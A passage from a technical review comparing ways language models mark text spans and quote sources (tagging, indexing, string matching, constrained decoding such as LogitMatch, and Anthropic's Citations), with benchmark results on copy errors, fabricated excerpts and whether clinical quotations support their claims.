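| Matching | `{"text": "[[]] * n", "label": "BUG"}` | 13 + m(29 + s) |

For a text of 10,000 characters with five spans of 60 characters each, tagging takes 10,140 characters, matching takes 458 and indexing takes 85. The gap is smaller when a text has many short spans. In one experiment, learners' texts averaged 867 characters and 14 grammatical errors, so tagging would take about 1,260 characters and matching about 480.

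The methods also fail in different ways. If a model copies out five spans and garbles one, software can still find the other four. A model that tags spans has to reproduce the whole text, so a mistake early on shifts the position of every later tag. Semin and colleagues' software therefore treats each tag's position only as an estimate. If the words there don't match, it searches the whole text and picks the nearest occurrence.

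With indexing, a model can't invent a quotation, but it can easily mark the wrong text. An existence check is almost useless here because any position within the function's length contains real characters. If the model miscounts by two and gives `[25:33]`, the software marks `n [[]] *`, which starts with the last letter of `return` but still passes the check.

### What goes wrong on four tasks

Semin and colleagues tested the methods on four tasks:

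- finding the names of people, organisations and places, in 7,523 texts in 13 languages
- finding grammatical errors in 504 texts by learners of English
- finding translation errors in 867 texts in nine languages
- finding word patterns in 1,000 random sequences of about 100 English words

The researchers ran four open models (Qwen3-8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B) and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The scores below are for GPT-5-mini and measure how well the marked characters overlap with the correct ones, ignoring labels. A perfect score is 100.

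| Method | Names | Grammar | Translation | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 80.3 | 41.3 | 27.5 | 73.0 |
| Indexing | 43.3 | 9.2 | 19.0 | 48.8 |
| Indexing, with positions inserted in the text | 85.2 | 32.6 | 24.9 | 83.2 |
| Matching | 82.3 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 48.4 |
| Matching, with an occurrence number | 83.0 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 76.4 |

A model can score low without marking spans badly. All five methods score under 30 on translation, probably because it is hard to decide what counts as an error and where it ends.

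Semin and colleagues also counted three kinds of technical failure to separate the causes: output that software can't parse, a copied span that isn't in the text (an unmatched span), and a label that isn't on the permitted list. Structured output, which forces the model to write valid JSON with a permitted label, mostly removes parsing errors and invalid labels. A few parsing errors remain because a model can get stuck in a loop and reach its token limit before closing the list. Preventing unmatched spans requires a constraint on the copied words themselves, such as the paper's LogitMatch.

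Spans often went unmatched because models tidied the text as they copied it. The texts in the names and grammar tasks have spaces around punctuation, an old convention in language processing, and the models tended to remove them. Llama 3.3, which produced the "Saint-Gaudens" copy, also removed the spaces from "Haute - Garonne" in the same sentence, so this habit can leave several spans in one answer unmatched.

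Indexing fails because models count characters badly. In a Czech translation of "anatomically accurate green M&M", GPT-5-mini marked characters 0 to 23, which cuts the word for "green" after its fourth letter. Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3-8B's indexing score on names from 26.5 to 74.1, in part because the model could number the characters one by one. But the numbering sometimes went on so long that the model used up its 16,384 tokens without answering.

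Inserting the positions into the text means the model doesn't have to count. For GPT-5-mini, this method gave the best result on names and patterns but did worse than tagging on grammar and translation. Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers make errors harder to notice, which would be a serious drawback for a critic, since its main job is to notice errors.

Another reason matching did poorly on grammar is that models that copied out spans marked more than three times as much text as the reference annotations, while models that inserted tags marked somewhat less than the reference. A tag can go around a single wrong letter, but models asked for a quotation seem to copy a whole phrase. A missing word cannot be copied, so the matching prompt told the model to copy the word before the gap, and the software then moved the mark to the end of that word. A critic could likewise quote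 the line before a missing line of code, provided the rater knows that the quoted line only shows where the gap is.

In a thesis on the same methods, *Span Labeling with Decoder-Only Large Language Models*, Semin (2026) concludes that no single method dominates. Matching still seems the natural choice for critiques of long texts, since it adds little overhead and gives the rater something to read.

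### Repeated phrases

The pattern task tests what happens when a phrase occurs more than once. A typical instruction is to find every word followed by "dry", except where "house" comes before it. The same two words can then be correct in one place and wrong in another, so copying them alone doesn't show which occurrence is meant.

To address this, Semin and colleagues added a field in which the model numbers the occurrence it is marking (first, second or third). On the pattern task, this raised scores by roughly 30 to 50 points, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini went from 48.4 to 76.4, and Gemma 4 31B from about 40 to 94.7.

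This result is better than models' trouble with counting would suggest, probably because the counts are small. Choosing between the first and second "lamp dry" is much easier than counting several hundred characters. The number can still be wrong, and if it points to another occurrence, an existence check will accept it.

The number made no clear difference for names and translation errors, because most of those spans occur only once. Text repeats far more often in code than in prose, so a critic of code would probably benefit from the number.

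### Models as annotators

In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) considered all three methods and chose matching. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, marked errors in machine-written texts such as weather forecasts and football reports, errors in translations, and propaganda techniques in news articles. In the prompt, the researchers asked for the exact text of each span and explained that software would later look for it by string matching. The search ignored case and took the first match. In preliminary tests, the models usually copied correctly and few phrases were ambiguous, though Kasner and colleagues give no rate.

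In a hand check of 216 of the models' annotations, 49.5% were completely correct. In a separate sample of 108 annotations by crowdworkers, who marked spans in a web interface and so didn't have to copy text, 45.3% were completely correct. The low figures for both groups show that most of the difficulty in this task is in judging the text, and an existence check would not reduce that difficulty.

Kasner and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4o occasionally marked a span as an error while giving a reason why it was correct. In one case it wrote that the description of a game's duration "aligns with the data". Bar-Shalom and colleagues' judge made the same kind of mistake. Asking for the explanation first can't be relied on to prevent it, because GPT-4o made it even though the output format put the reason before the span. A separate field for the final decision looks safer.

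It does seem to matter that the model copies the words while it is judging them. Huang, He and colleagues (2025), in *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compared three ways of marking false statements in chatbot answers:

1. A model copied out the false passages, and software searched for them.
2. A model broke the answer into separate facts and checked each one, and another prompt then asked for the words that each false fact came from.
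3. A model corrected the answer with as few changes as possible, and software marked the words that had changed.

On English answers, the overlap with human annotations was 0.56 for the first method, 0.22 for the second and 0.53 for the third, where 1 is perfect. The second method identified false facts reasonably well, but Huang and colleagues called its mapping from facts back to words "extremely unreliable". The third needed a more expensive reasoning model. It also finds errors by looking at what the model corrects while copying, so it works only if the model corrects nothing else.

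### Error rates in Czech and Slovak

For *Can LLMs Extract Human-like Fine-grained Evidence for Evidence-based Fact-checking?* (2025), Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová paired 186 claims in Czech or Slovak with relevant documents. They told sixteen models to find the shortest passages that supported each claim and copy them verbatim, but nothing forced the models to copy exactly. The table gives the share of the 186 samples for which each model's output was invalid.

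| Model | Invalid (%) | Model | Invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.3 | gpt-oss 20B | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 685B | 7.0 | Gemma 3 12B | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | gpt-oss 120B | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.7 | Qwen3 32B | 35.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 17.7 | Phi-4 14B | 36.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.2 | Qwen3 14B | 40.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.4 | Gemma 3 4B | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 28.5 | Mixtral 8×7B | 61.8 |

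Jarolím and colleagues see a general tendency for larger models to do better, with a few exceptions, but those exceptions are large. Llama 3.1 8B failed half as often as Llama 3.3 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters, and the two gpt-oss models failed about equally often despite a sixfold difference in size. Mixtral, the worst model, seems to fit the tendency only because they count it as having 7 billion parameters. It has about 47 billion in total, spread over eight sub-networks per layer. Ranking it by that figure lowers the correlation between size and success from about 0.6 to about 0.3.

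These rates count samples rather than quotations, so they are higher than the share of quotations that are bad. For example, if one unmatched span makes a sample invalid, and a model copies three spans per sample, each with an independent 10% chance of going wrong, then about 27% of samples will be invalid (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). Some outputs may also have been invalid because their lists were badly formed. The models are open models from 2025 or earlier, and the languages may have made copying harder.

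Failures of this kind can also distort other measurements. Qwen3 14B's valid outputs agreed better with one annotator (56 on a scale of 100) than the two annotators did with each other (48). But the model's score leaves out the 40% of samples where its output was invalid. Jarolím and colleagues warn that these samples may be the harder ones, which would make the model look better than it is.

### The instruction and the matching rule

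A much newer model can also have a low match rate if nobody tells it to copy exactly. Chen and Ou (2026), in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion*, had models draft education plans for children with special needs. Each plan lists the parent's concerns, with a quotation for each. Chen and Ou counted a quotation as verbatim if it occurred in the interview transcript after they removed all spaces and standardised the character codes. Breeze-7B, the one small model in the table, appears both before and after training on 582 example plans.

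| Model | Quotations found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38 of 40 | 95.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34 of 36 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15 of 32 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 32 | 40.6% |
| Breeze-7B | 7 of 28 | 25.0% |
| Breeze-7B after training | 17 of 21 | 81.0% |

The instruction was to give concerns in the parent's own words, but it did not require exact copies. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash may therefore have tidied up the spoken language, which is a reasonable reading of the instruction. Breeze-7B's improvement supports this explanation, because it was given example plans that showed what counted as a quotation. All 42 quotations in the plans that teachers had checked by hand were verbatim.

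The matching rule accounts for part of the gap. When Chen and Ou also ignored punctuation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both rose to 59.4% (19 of 32). Punctuation alone caused 4 of GPT-5.4's 17 failures and 6 of Gemini's 19.

All these figures come from only ten model-written interviews. Even if every quotation were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 would run from about 31% to 64%. The gap to DeepSeek-V3.2 is too large to be chance, but it reflects how the two models interpreted a vague instruction more than how well they can copy.

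*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite order. It had six models answer questions about veterinary medicine from up to ten scientific articles, supporting each claim with excerpts and their line numbers. GPT-5.4's excerpts exactly matched the lines it cited 80.2% of the time, compared with 71.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the software accepted a match anywhere in the article and allowed ellipses, the rates rose to 95.2% and 89.4%. The language, texts and instruction all differ from Chen and Ou's, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them. It does mean that a model's match rate on one task can't simply be carried over to another.

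The best models can now copy text almost perfectly when the task is clear. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested clinical answers, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the check, compared with 69.0% of those from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Miscopied or invented

Most of these experiments only count unmatched spans, but Kartáč and colleagues also classified them. Their software first searched for each of about 12,650 excerpts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified the unmatched ones as differing only in formatting, faithfully paraphrased, or at least partly fabricated. The table combines the results of both steps, as percentages of each model's excerpts.

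| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Elsewhere in the article, or with ellipses | Formatting differs | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
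| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

For five of the six models, fabricated excerpts were under 2% of the total. Of GPT-5.4's excerpts that failed the strictest check, only about 1 in 28 was fabricated. Most of the others were real passages with an ellipsis in place of omitted words. For Mistral Small 4, the smallest of the six, about 1 in 4 of the failed excerpts was fabricated.

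The matching rule also changes these proportions. A looser rule removes the harmless failures first, so fabrications make up a larger share of the excerpts still unmatched. For Mistral Small 4, that share rises from 25% to 36% when the software accepts ellipses and wrong line numbers.

The classifier agreed with Kartáč and colleagues' hand labels on 89 of 100 excerpts, but it missed about one in six of the fabricated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro also sorted its own excerpts, but so few of them were in question that this could hardly affect the overall results.

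Some failures fit none of the three groups well. In a project related to his search experiments, McCammon asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage. It usually complied, but once it joined pieces from separate places into one continuous quotation. A search for the whole quotation fails, even though the model invented none of the words. If the join changes the meaning, the quotation is as bad as a fabricated one.

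Paraphrases are also a bigger problem in a critique than in a medical answer. A faithful paraphrase of a dosage recommendation can still support a claim about the dosage, but a critic may be objecting to the wording that the paraphrase changes.

When the text is in context, an unmatched span from a strong model is usually a miscopy or a paraphrase. Many of the failed quotations from Maniparambil and colleagues' mathematics critics were also paraphrases. It therefore makes sense to look for the nearest real passage before treating such a span as an invention. A small model like Mistral Small 4 invents spans often enough that a person should compare the span with that passage before relying on the comment.

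## Constrained decoding: allowing only text that exists

Constrained decoding acts while the model is writing a quotation, unlike the checks described so far, which run afterwards. Before picking each token, the software can set the model's scores (called logits) for unwanted tokens to minus infinity, which reduces their probability to zero. If it does this to every token that would depart from the source, the model can't write a quotation that the source doesn't contain.

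GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter question-answering model, was an early example. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained it to write a claim, the title of a web page and a quotation from that page, with markers around each part. After the opening quotation marker, the software allowed only tokens that started or continued a passage from the source, or closed the quotation. The example answers in one prompt join separate passages with "[...]", so a GopherCite quotation could leave words out. After a short round of training, the model copied perfectly about 75% of the time even without the constraint. The constraint was a prototype, and in later training Menick and colleagues still subtracted points for quotations that didn't match.

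### LogitMatch, word by word

Semin and colleagues designed LogitMatch for models that list spans in JSON, with the copied text in one field and a label in another. LogitMatch has three modes. In default mode, the model writes freely. When it opens the field for the copied text, the software switches to select mode and allows only tokens that occur in the source. After the model picks one, the software switches to copy mode, where the model can only continue the source from that point or close the quotation.

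Suppose the source is the sentence "The loop does not terminate when n is zero", and a critic is about to misquote it without the "not". If each word is one token, the model's output could develop like this:

| Mode | What the software allows | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything | `{"text": "` |
| Select | Any word in the sentence | The |
| Copy | "loop" or a closing quotation mark | loop |
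| Copy | "does" or a closing quotation mark | does |
| Copy | "not" or a closing quotation mark | not |
| Copy | "terminate" or a closing quotation mark | terminate |
| Copy | "when" or a closing quotation mark | A closing quotation mark |
| Default | Anything | The label |

After "does", the model may give "terminate" the highest score, but the software has blocked that word, so the model can't write "The loop does terminate". It has to write "not" or end the quotation at "The loop does". However, it could have started the quotation just after "not" and written "terminate when n is zero". That quotation also hides the negation, and LogitMatch allows it because the words are consecutive in the source.

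Tokens are harder to handle than whole words because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Semin and colleagues give the example of "Hello.", which the software may split into "Hello" and a full stop when it prepares the input, while the model might start with "Hel" and continue with "lo". If the software allowed only the source's own next token, it would block "Hel", even though the finished text would be identical. LogitMatch therefore has to allow every token that matches the beginning of the remaining text.

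Some tokens also include text from both inside and outside the quotation. A single token can hold the opening quotation mark and the word "London", or the end of a word, the closing mark and a comma. These strings usually don't occur in the source, so a simple rule that allows only tokens found there would block them. The software has to divide the token at the quotation mark, check one part against the source and treat the other as JSON.

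Repeated phrases, such as the four `n`s in `n_lists`, remain ambiguous because the finished JSON doesn't record which occurrence the model copied. Adding an occurrence number helps, but LogitMatch doesn't constrain that number, so the model can still miscount.

LogitMatch removes unmatched spans, but its effect on accuracy is small and uneven. Qwen3-8B's score for grammatical errors rose from 12.1 to 17.4 out of 100, probably because the learners' texts contain odd spacing that the model would otherwise tidy. Its other scores fell slightly, from 74.1 to 73.3 for names, from 11.4 to 11.2 for translation errors and from 42.8 to 40.1 for patterns. In his thesis on the method, Semin describes the change in accuracy as negligible and the guarantee that spans match as "decoupled from accuracy".

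The scoring may explain some of the losses. The software drops any span it can't match to the text, so that span doesn't count as a false alarm. LogitMatch forces the model to copy text that exists, so the software keeps the span and counts it as a false alarm if it is wrong.

### Constrained tagging

Semin and colleagues also tried to constrain tagging but gave up because of problems with tokens at the edges of the tags. Štulc and Drchal solved those problems in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026). In their format, a model marking the bug in `n_lists` would retype the function and write its second line as `return <SPAN><LABEL>BUG</LABEL>[[]] * n</SPAN>`.

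The software uses a trie, a tree that stores strings by their shared beginnings, to find the tokens that can continue the text. The trie contains every token in the model's vocabulary. Starting at the root, the software follows the remaining text through the trie and collects each token it completes. If the remaining text starts with "Hello" and the vocabulary contains "H", "Hel" and "Hello", the software finds all three.

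The trie branches on bytes instead of letters because a token can hold just part of a character, such as one of the two bytes in the Czech letter "č". Branching on bytes also lets a tag open or close between any two characters, even inside a word. This is useful for marking translation errors, since 22% of the error spans in the test data start or end inside a word, typically at a wrong grammatical ending.

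A four-state machine controls where tags can appear. Outside a span, the software allows tokens that continue the copied text or begin a tag. Once a tag has begun, it allows only tokens that spell out one of the permitted labels. Inside a span, the model can continue copying or, if the span already contains some text, close the tag. It can finish its answer only after copying the whole text.

The software tracks how much of the source the model has copied, so it can record each span's position without searching for it. When the tag in the `n_lists` example opens, the model has copied 27 characters, so the span starts at position 27. Repeated text causes no ambiguity either, because a tag around the last `n` in the function marks only that `n`.

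The same method can mark omissions, because for some labels the software allows an empty span at the point where something is missing, such as a word left out of a sentence. A critic could use an empty span to show where a line of code should go, instead of quoting a neighbouring line.

A span can't start at a `<`, which would be inconvenient for code. The tags are ordinary text, so an angle bracket in the source looks the same as the start of a tag. The software resolves this by copying any bracket that comes next in the source. Only 2 of about 19,200 correct spans in the test data start at a `<`, but a critic of code would probably need to mark comparisons and HTML tags more often.

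Applying the constraint to the whole output would also prevent the model from reasoning, because it could only copy. Štulc and Drchal therefore let the model reason freely and apply the constraint after the marker that ends its reasoning. Some models can skip reasoning, so for those the software initially allows either the marker that starts reasoning or a token of the constrained answer. LogitMatch also leaves the reasoning unconstrained.

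### How well the guarantee held

Štulc and Drchal tested six open models on six datasets, which covered names, toxic comments, legal passages, translation errors and grammatical errors. Only 56 of 255,312 constrained outputs (0.022%) failed to reproduce the source. In each case, the model either never finished its reasoning or reached its limit of 18,000 tokens before it finished copying, so none of the failures was a copying error.

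The models failed much more often on long texts. When they received one item at a time, they failed 10 times in about 253,000 outputs. Štulc and Drchal also joined 64 sentences at a time into one text to simulate a long document, and the models failed 46 times in about 2,400 outputs, or 1.9%. A critic often reads texts longer than a sentence or a short passage, so the higher rate is probably more relevant.

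In the comparison method, models returned a JSON list of spans, each with a few words of context copied from the source, and software searched for that context. The search failed for 8.5% of spans overall and 22.4% of those in legal passages. Enforcing valid JSON did not solve this. When tagging ran without the constraint, the models altered the text in 34.6% of outputs, and the software discarded every span in those outputs.

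Despite these failures, the list prompt was more accurate than constrained tagging on four of the six datasets. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over six combinations of model and reasoning setting. Credit requires both the correct label and the correct location.

| Task | List prompt | Tagging without the constraint | Constrained tagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in English news | 77.1 | 57.1 | 70.4 |
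| Names in 12 languages | 84.0 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Toxic parts of comments | 27.9 | 24.2 | 16.9 |
| Answers in legal passages | 33.4 | 32.4 | 34.4 |
| Translation errors | 9.5 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Grammatical errors | 37.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |

The smallest model, Gemma 4 E2B, considerably lowers the averages for constrained tagging. On legal passages, Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning scored 41.8 with constrained tagging and 17.4 with the list prompt. But Qwen3.8-27B did better with the list prompt on both sets of names, on toxic comments and on grammatical errors, so the small model doesn't explain the whole gap.

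Most of the remaining errors came from marking the wrong text. A model that retypes everything can open a tag at any point, and the models opened too many. On legal passages, 66.9% of their tagged spans did not overlap a correct answer, compared with 44.6% for the list prompt. The tagged spans were also too long, averaging 138 characters compared with 63 for the correct answers. CriticGPT's forced highlights may have had a similar effect.

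Constrained tagging missed the fewest correct spans on every dataset. Štulc and Drchal intend it as an aid for human annotators, who can reject a wrong mark more easily than they can find a span the model missed. Whether that holds for critiques depends on how much time the rater spends on each false alarm.

The constraint made tagging worse on average on only one dataset, toxic comments. Almost half of these comments have no passage that most annotators marked as toxic, so the correct answer is often to mark nothing. When an unconstrained model altered such a comment, the software discarded the model's tags, including any false alarms. The constraint kept those tags usable, even the wrong ones, which probably explains at least part of the drop.

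A search that tolerates misplaced spans can also recover much of what the constraint saves. When Semin and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B with unconstrained tagging on the grammar task, their software searched for misplaced spans instead of discarding the output, and the model scored 52.9. For the same model, Štulc and Drchal report 36.3 without the constraint and 50.7 with it. The two studies' prompts differed, so the small gap between 52.9 and 50.7 means little, but a strong model with a good search was clearly not at a great disadvantage.

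### Real words, wrong passage

A constraint can make a bad quotation harder to detect. Suppose a critic of `n_lists` is about to quote `return [0] * n`, which is not in the function, and comment that it returns zeros. Without a constraint, software can catch the invented quotation with an existence check. Under the constraint, the model can write `return [` but not the zero, because the source continues with another bracket. It may then copy the rest of the real line, `return [[]] * n`, and still make the same false comment. The existence check accepts this misattached quotation, so detecting the error requires a support check.

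The order of the quotation and the comment might matter. If the model copies the quotation first, it may adjust its comment to fit the real line. GopherCite wrote its claim first, so the quotation couldn't change the claim.

The software could also preserve the warning by recording what it blocked. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues compared the score of the correct source token with that of the highest-scoring alternative. For most correctly copied tokens, the source token scored far higher, while errors clustered where the two scores were close. If the decoder overrode the model's choice to avoid `[0]`, it could flag the quotation for a person to check. Some flags would be harmless, since the model might only have been about to correct a spelling mistake.

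Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested how often quotations guaranteed to exist in the source come from the right passage. Two open models answered questions from documents and supported each claim with a quotation. In one version, the prompt asked for exact copies. In another, a constraint limited quotations to text from the document. In the third, the model wrote freely, and software replaced inexact quotations with the most similar passage if the two shared enough words. The table shows how closely the quotations overlapped with the correct evidence, from 0 to 100.

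| Questions | Model | Prompt only | Constrained | Replaced afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| General knowledge | Gemma 3 12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Biomedical | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Biomedical | Gemma 3 12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
| 32 specialist fields | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| 32 specialist fields | Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

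The constraint usually helped, but scores still ranged from 17.4 to 55.1 even though every quotation was guaranteed to be real. Replacing quotations afterwards did at least as well in all six rows. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that the constraint is too strict, because the software discards an answer if the model repeatedly fails to follow the required structure. Their result supports searching for the nearest passage and showing the source's own words.

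GopherCite is an earlier example. When the original Gopher model received only a few example answers and had to quote under the constraint, human raters judged 20.7% of its answers to long-form questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. The share rose to 42.1% when software instead chose the passage most similar to a finished answer. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software picked longer passages and could choose among eight search results. But both methods quoted real text, so whether the quotations existed can't explain the difference. After training on human ratings, and with the best of 16 answers selected, GopherCite reached 66.9%.

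A model that can output only source text can still start or stop copying in the wrong place, even when the instructions clearly identify the passage. Zhang and colleagues had three small open models copy passages from contracts, scientific articles, code and lists of random keys. Without a constraint, 51.9% of outputs were exactly right, compared with 51.6% under a simple rule that allowed only continuations of the source. The rule raised accuracy on code from 76.9% to 89.4% but lowered it on contracts from 13.7% to zero.

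The contract task required the model to put the copied clauses inside JSON strings. JSON writes a quotation mark as `\"` and a line break as `\n`, and neither form normally appears in a contract, so a strict rule could block the correct output. That may be why every contract failed. A critic that quotes code in JSON could have the same problem, since programs contain many quotation marks and line breaks.

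Zhang and colleagues' own method, CopyGen, raised the average to 70.3%. It proposes a stretch of source text to copy and keeps only the part that passes a check. For this check, a small trained component adjusts the score of each source token. On scientific articles, the typical proposal was 197 tokens long, and CopyGen kept 140. Unlike LogitMatch, CopyGen doesn't guarantee that quotations exist, because the model can still write freely when CopyGen isn't copying. Training the models on the task without CopyGen raised the average more, to 91.3%.

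None of these methods tests whether a quotation supports the comment attached to it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a summarisation system that checks existence and support separately. A model writes each claim and its supporting quotation in separate fields, ordinary software finds the quotation in the source, and another step scores whether the quotation supports the claim. The system repeats the support check after any rewriting, since new wording can go beyond what the quotation shows.

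### Access to the scores and longer outputs

Constrained decoding requires changing token scores while the model is writing. Software for running open models allows this. For example, vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* includes a demonstration that blocks every token except one. An interface that returns only finished text doesn't allow it, so Semin and colleagues could test GPT-5-mini with ordinary prompts but not with LogitMatch.

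The blocking itself takes almost no time. Štulc and Drchal measured 19.5 tokens per second with the constraint and 19.4 without it. The main overhead of constrained tagging is retyping the source. On legal passages, which rarely had more than one answer to mark, tagging produced 3.6 times as many tokens as the list prompt. When the models reasoned first, the ratio fell to 1.3, because both methods then used many tokens for reasoning. On learners' essays with many errors, tagging without reasoning was faster than writing a list.

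Long texts can also make a weak model mark the wrong things. For names in English news, Gemma 4 E2B's score fell from 56.4 to 8.5 when it tagged 64 sentences in one output. With the list prompt, it still scored 50.5. Gemma 4 31B did not have this problem and scored 86.6 on the longer texts.

The tagging format also has room for a label but not for a comment. A developer could number the spans and ask for the comments in a separate step, but would need to check that each comment belongs to its numbered span. LogitMatch is easier to use for critiques because the JSON entry for each quotation can include a comment field.

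### Pointers instead of retyped text

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has an interface that returns quotations without the model retyping them. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the software divides each document into sentences. The model writes its answer and cites those sentences in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into a position and the text found there. The developer doesn't pay for the quoted text as output.

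In the documentation's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." When the model answers that the grass is green, the interface attaches the first sentence and its position, from character 0 to character 20. For PDFs, it gives page numbers instead. If developers divide a document into their own blocks, it returns block numbers.

Anthropic has described the results as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". It also says, in a guide with code examples, that the interface won't return a citation to a document or location that the developer did not provide. Because the quoted words come from the document itself, the model can't correct a misspelling or drop a "not" when quoting. It can still choose a sentence that doesn't support its claim, since a pointer to the sentence about the sky is valid even if the claim is about the grass.

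A developer could use the interface for critiques by supplying the text under review as the document. The smallest unit a critique could point to would then be a sentence, which is often precise enough for prose. Code doesn't divide into sentences, so it would be better to supply each line as a block. A pointer to the second line of `n_lists` would lead the rater to the bug, but it couldn't single out `* n`.

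The interface also doesn't ensure that every claim has a citation. If a prompt asks for only JSON, the answer may contain few citations or none. For tasks that extract several values from a document, Anthropic advises developers to check that each value has at least one citation. Critique software would need a similar check for comments that cite no text.

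## Clinical and legal tests: quotations that do not support the claim

Strong models can now copy text from their input almost without error, but the quotations they choose often don't support their claims. When fourteen models answered medical questions with quotations from guidelines, most of them quoted the right passage but too little of it. Models checking legal citations often approved pages unrelated to the claim. In many of those cases, a string search run first would have found the error.

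### Following a claim through the checks

In *Verifiable by Construction*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had the models answer 222 questions based on four American guidelines, on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. They picked 74 subsections and had GPT-4o mini write three questions about each, one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the subject with a patient.

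One model chose the relevant guideline sections for each question in advance, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so differences in search ability could not affect the comparison. Each model wrote two or three sentences and, after each claim, had to add a marker containing the section's identifier and "a SHORT verbatim passage" from that section.

Every answer then went through four steps:

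1. Software removed the markers and split the answer into sentences, and a model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. Software checked whether each claim had a citation. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. Software searched the cited section for the quotation.
4. A model judged whether the quotations that passed step 3 supported the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradicted it.

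The judge in step 4 received the question, the claim and the quotations, but not the guideline. It could use the question to identify which patient a claim was about, but not as evidence. It therefore tested whether a busy clinician could confirm the claim from the quotation alone.

### Exact, normalised and elided matches

Step 3 accepted an exact match or either of two looser ones. The normalised match ignored case, treated curly and straight quotation marks alike, and removed the guideline's reference numbers, bullets and table markup. Unlike the check in the debate experiments, it kept decimal points, so "1.5 mg" would not match "15 mg".

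The other loose match was for quotations that replace some words with an ellipsis. The software split the quotation at each ellipsis and looked for the fragments in the cited section, in their original order. It ignored fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two fragments had to remain. This rule would accept the shortened sentence about the bile duct that failed the check in one of the debates.

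It would also accept some misleading quotations, because the description doesn't limit how far apart the fragments can be. Suppose a guideline section says, "Low-dose aspirin is reasonable for selected adults aged 40 to 70," and several paragraphs later warns of harm in "adults over 70". A model could quote this as "Low-dose aspirin is reasonable for ... adults over 70", which reverses the advice. The quotation would pass because both fragments appear in the section in that order.

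Ignoring short fragments also lets some false quotations pass. In "Low-dose aspirin ... is safe ... adults over 70", the middle fragment has seven characters. The software would skip it and accept the quotation even if the words "is safe" appear nowhere in the guideline.

A limit on the distance between fragments, like the 300 tokens in OpenNovelty, would prevent some of these joins, but not one between neighbouring sentences. Asking for separate quotations is safer. Later in the study, the researchers told a model to give two entries "rather than joining two passages". A reader can then see that the passages are separate, and software can show the text around each.

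The elided rule hardly affected the results of this study. It accounted for 7.3% of GPT-4.1 mini's citations, about 2% of those from GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-4.7 Flash, and at most 0.3% for each of the other models. Normalisation mattered more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall, 69.0% of its citations passed, but only 44.8% were exact, and another 23.9% passed after normalisation.

### Where the claims drop out

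The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each step, for six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Cited | Quoted verbatim | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 |
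| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

The two weakest models in the table lost many claims in the early steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 often ended with a summary that had no citation, and almost a third of its citations failed the search. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, where only the last claim counted as cited. When the researchers let a citation cover up to five earlier claims, GPT-4.1 mini's coverage rose from 49.6% to 86.3%. But a reader who finds five quotations together at the end of an answer still has to work out which claim each one belongs to.

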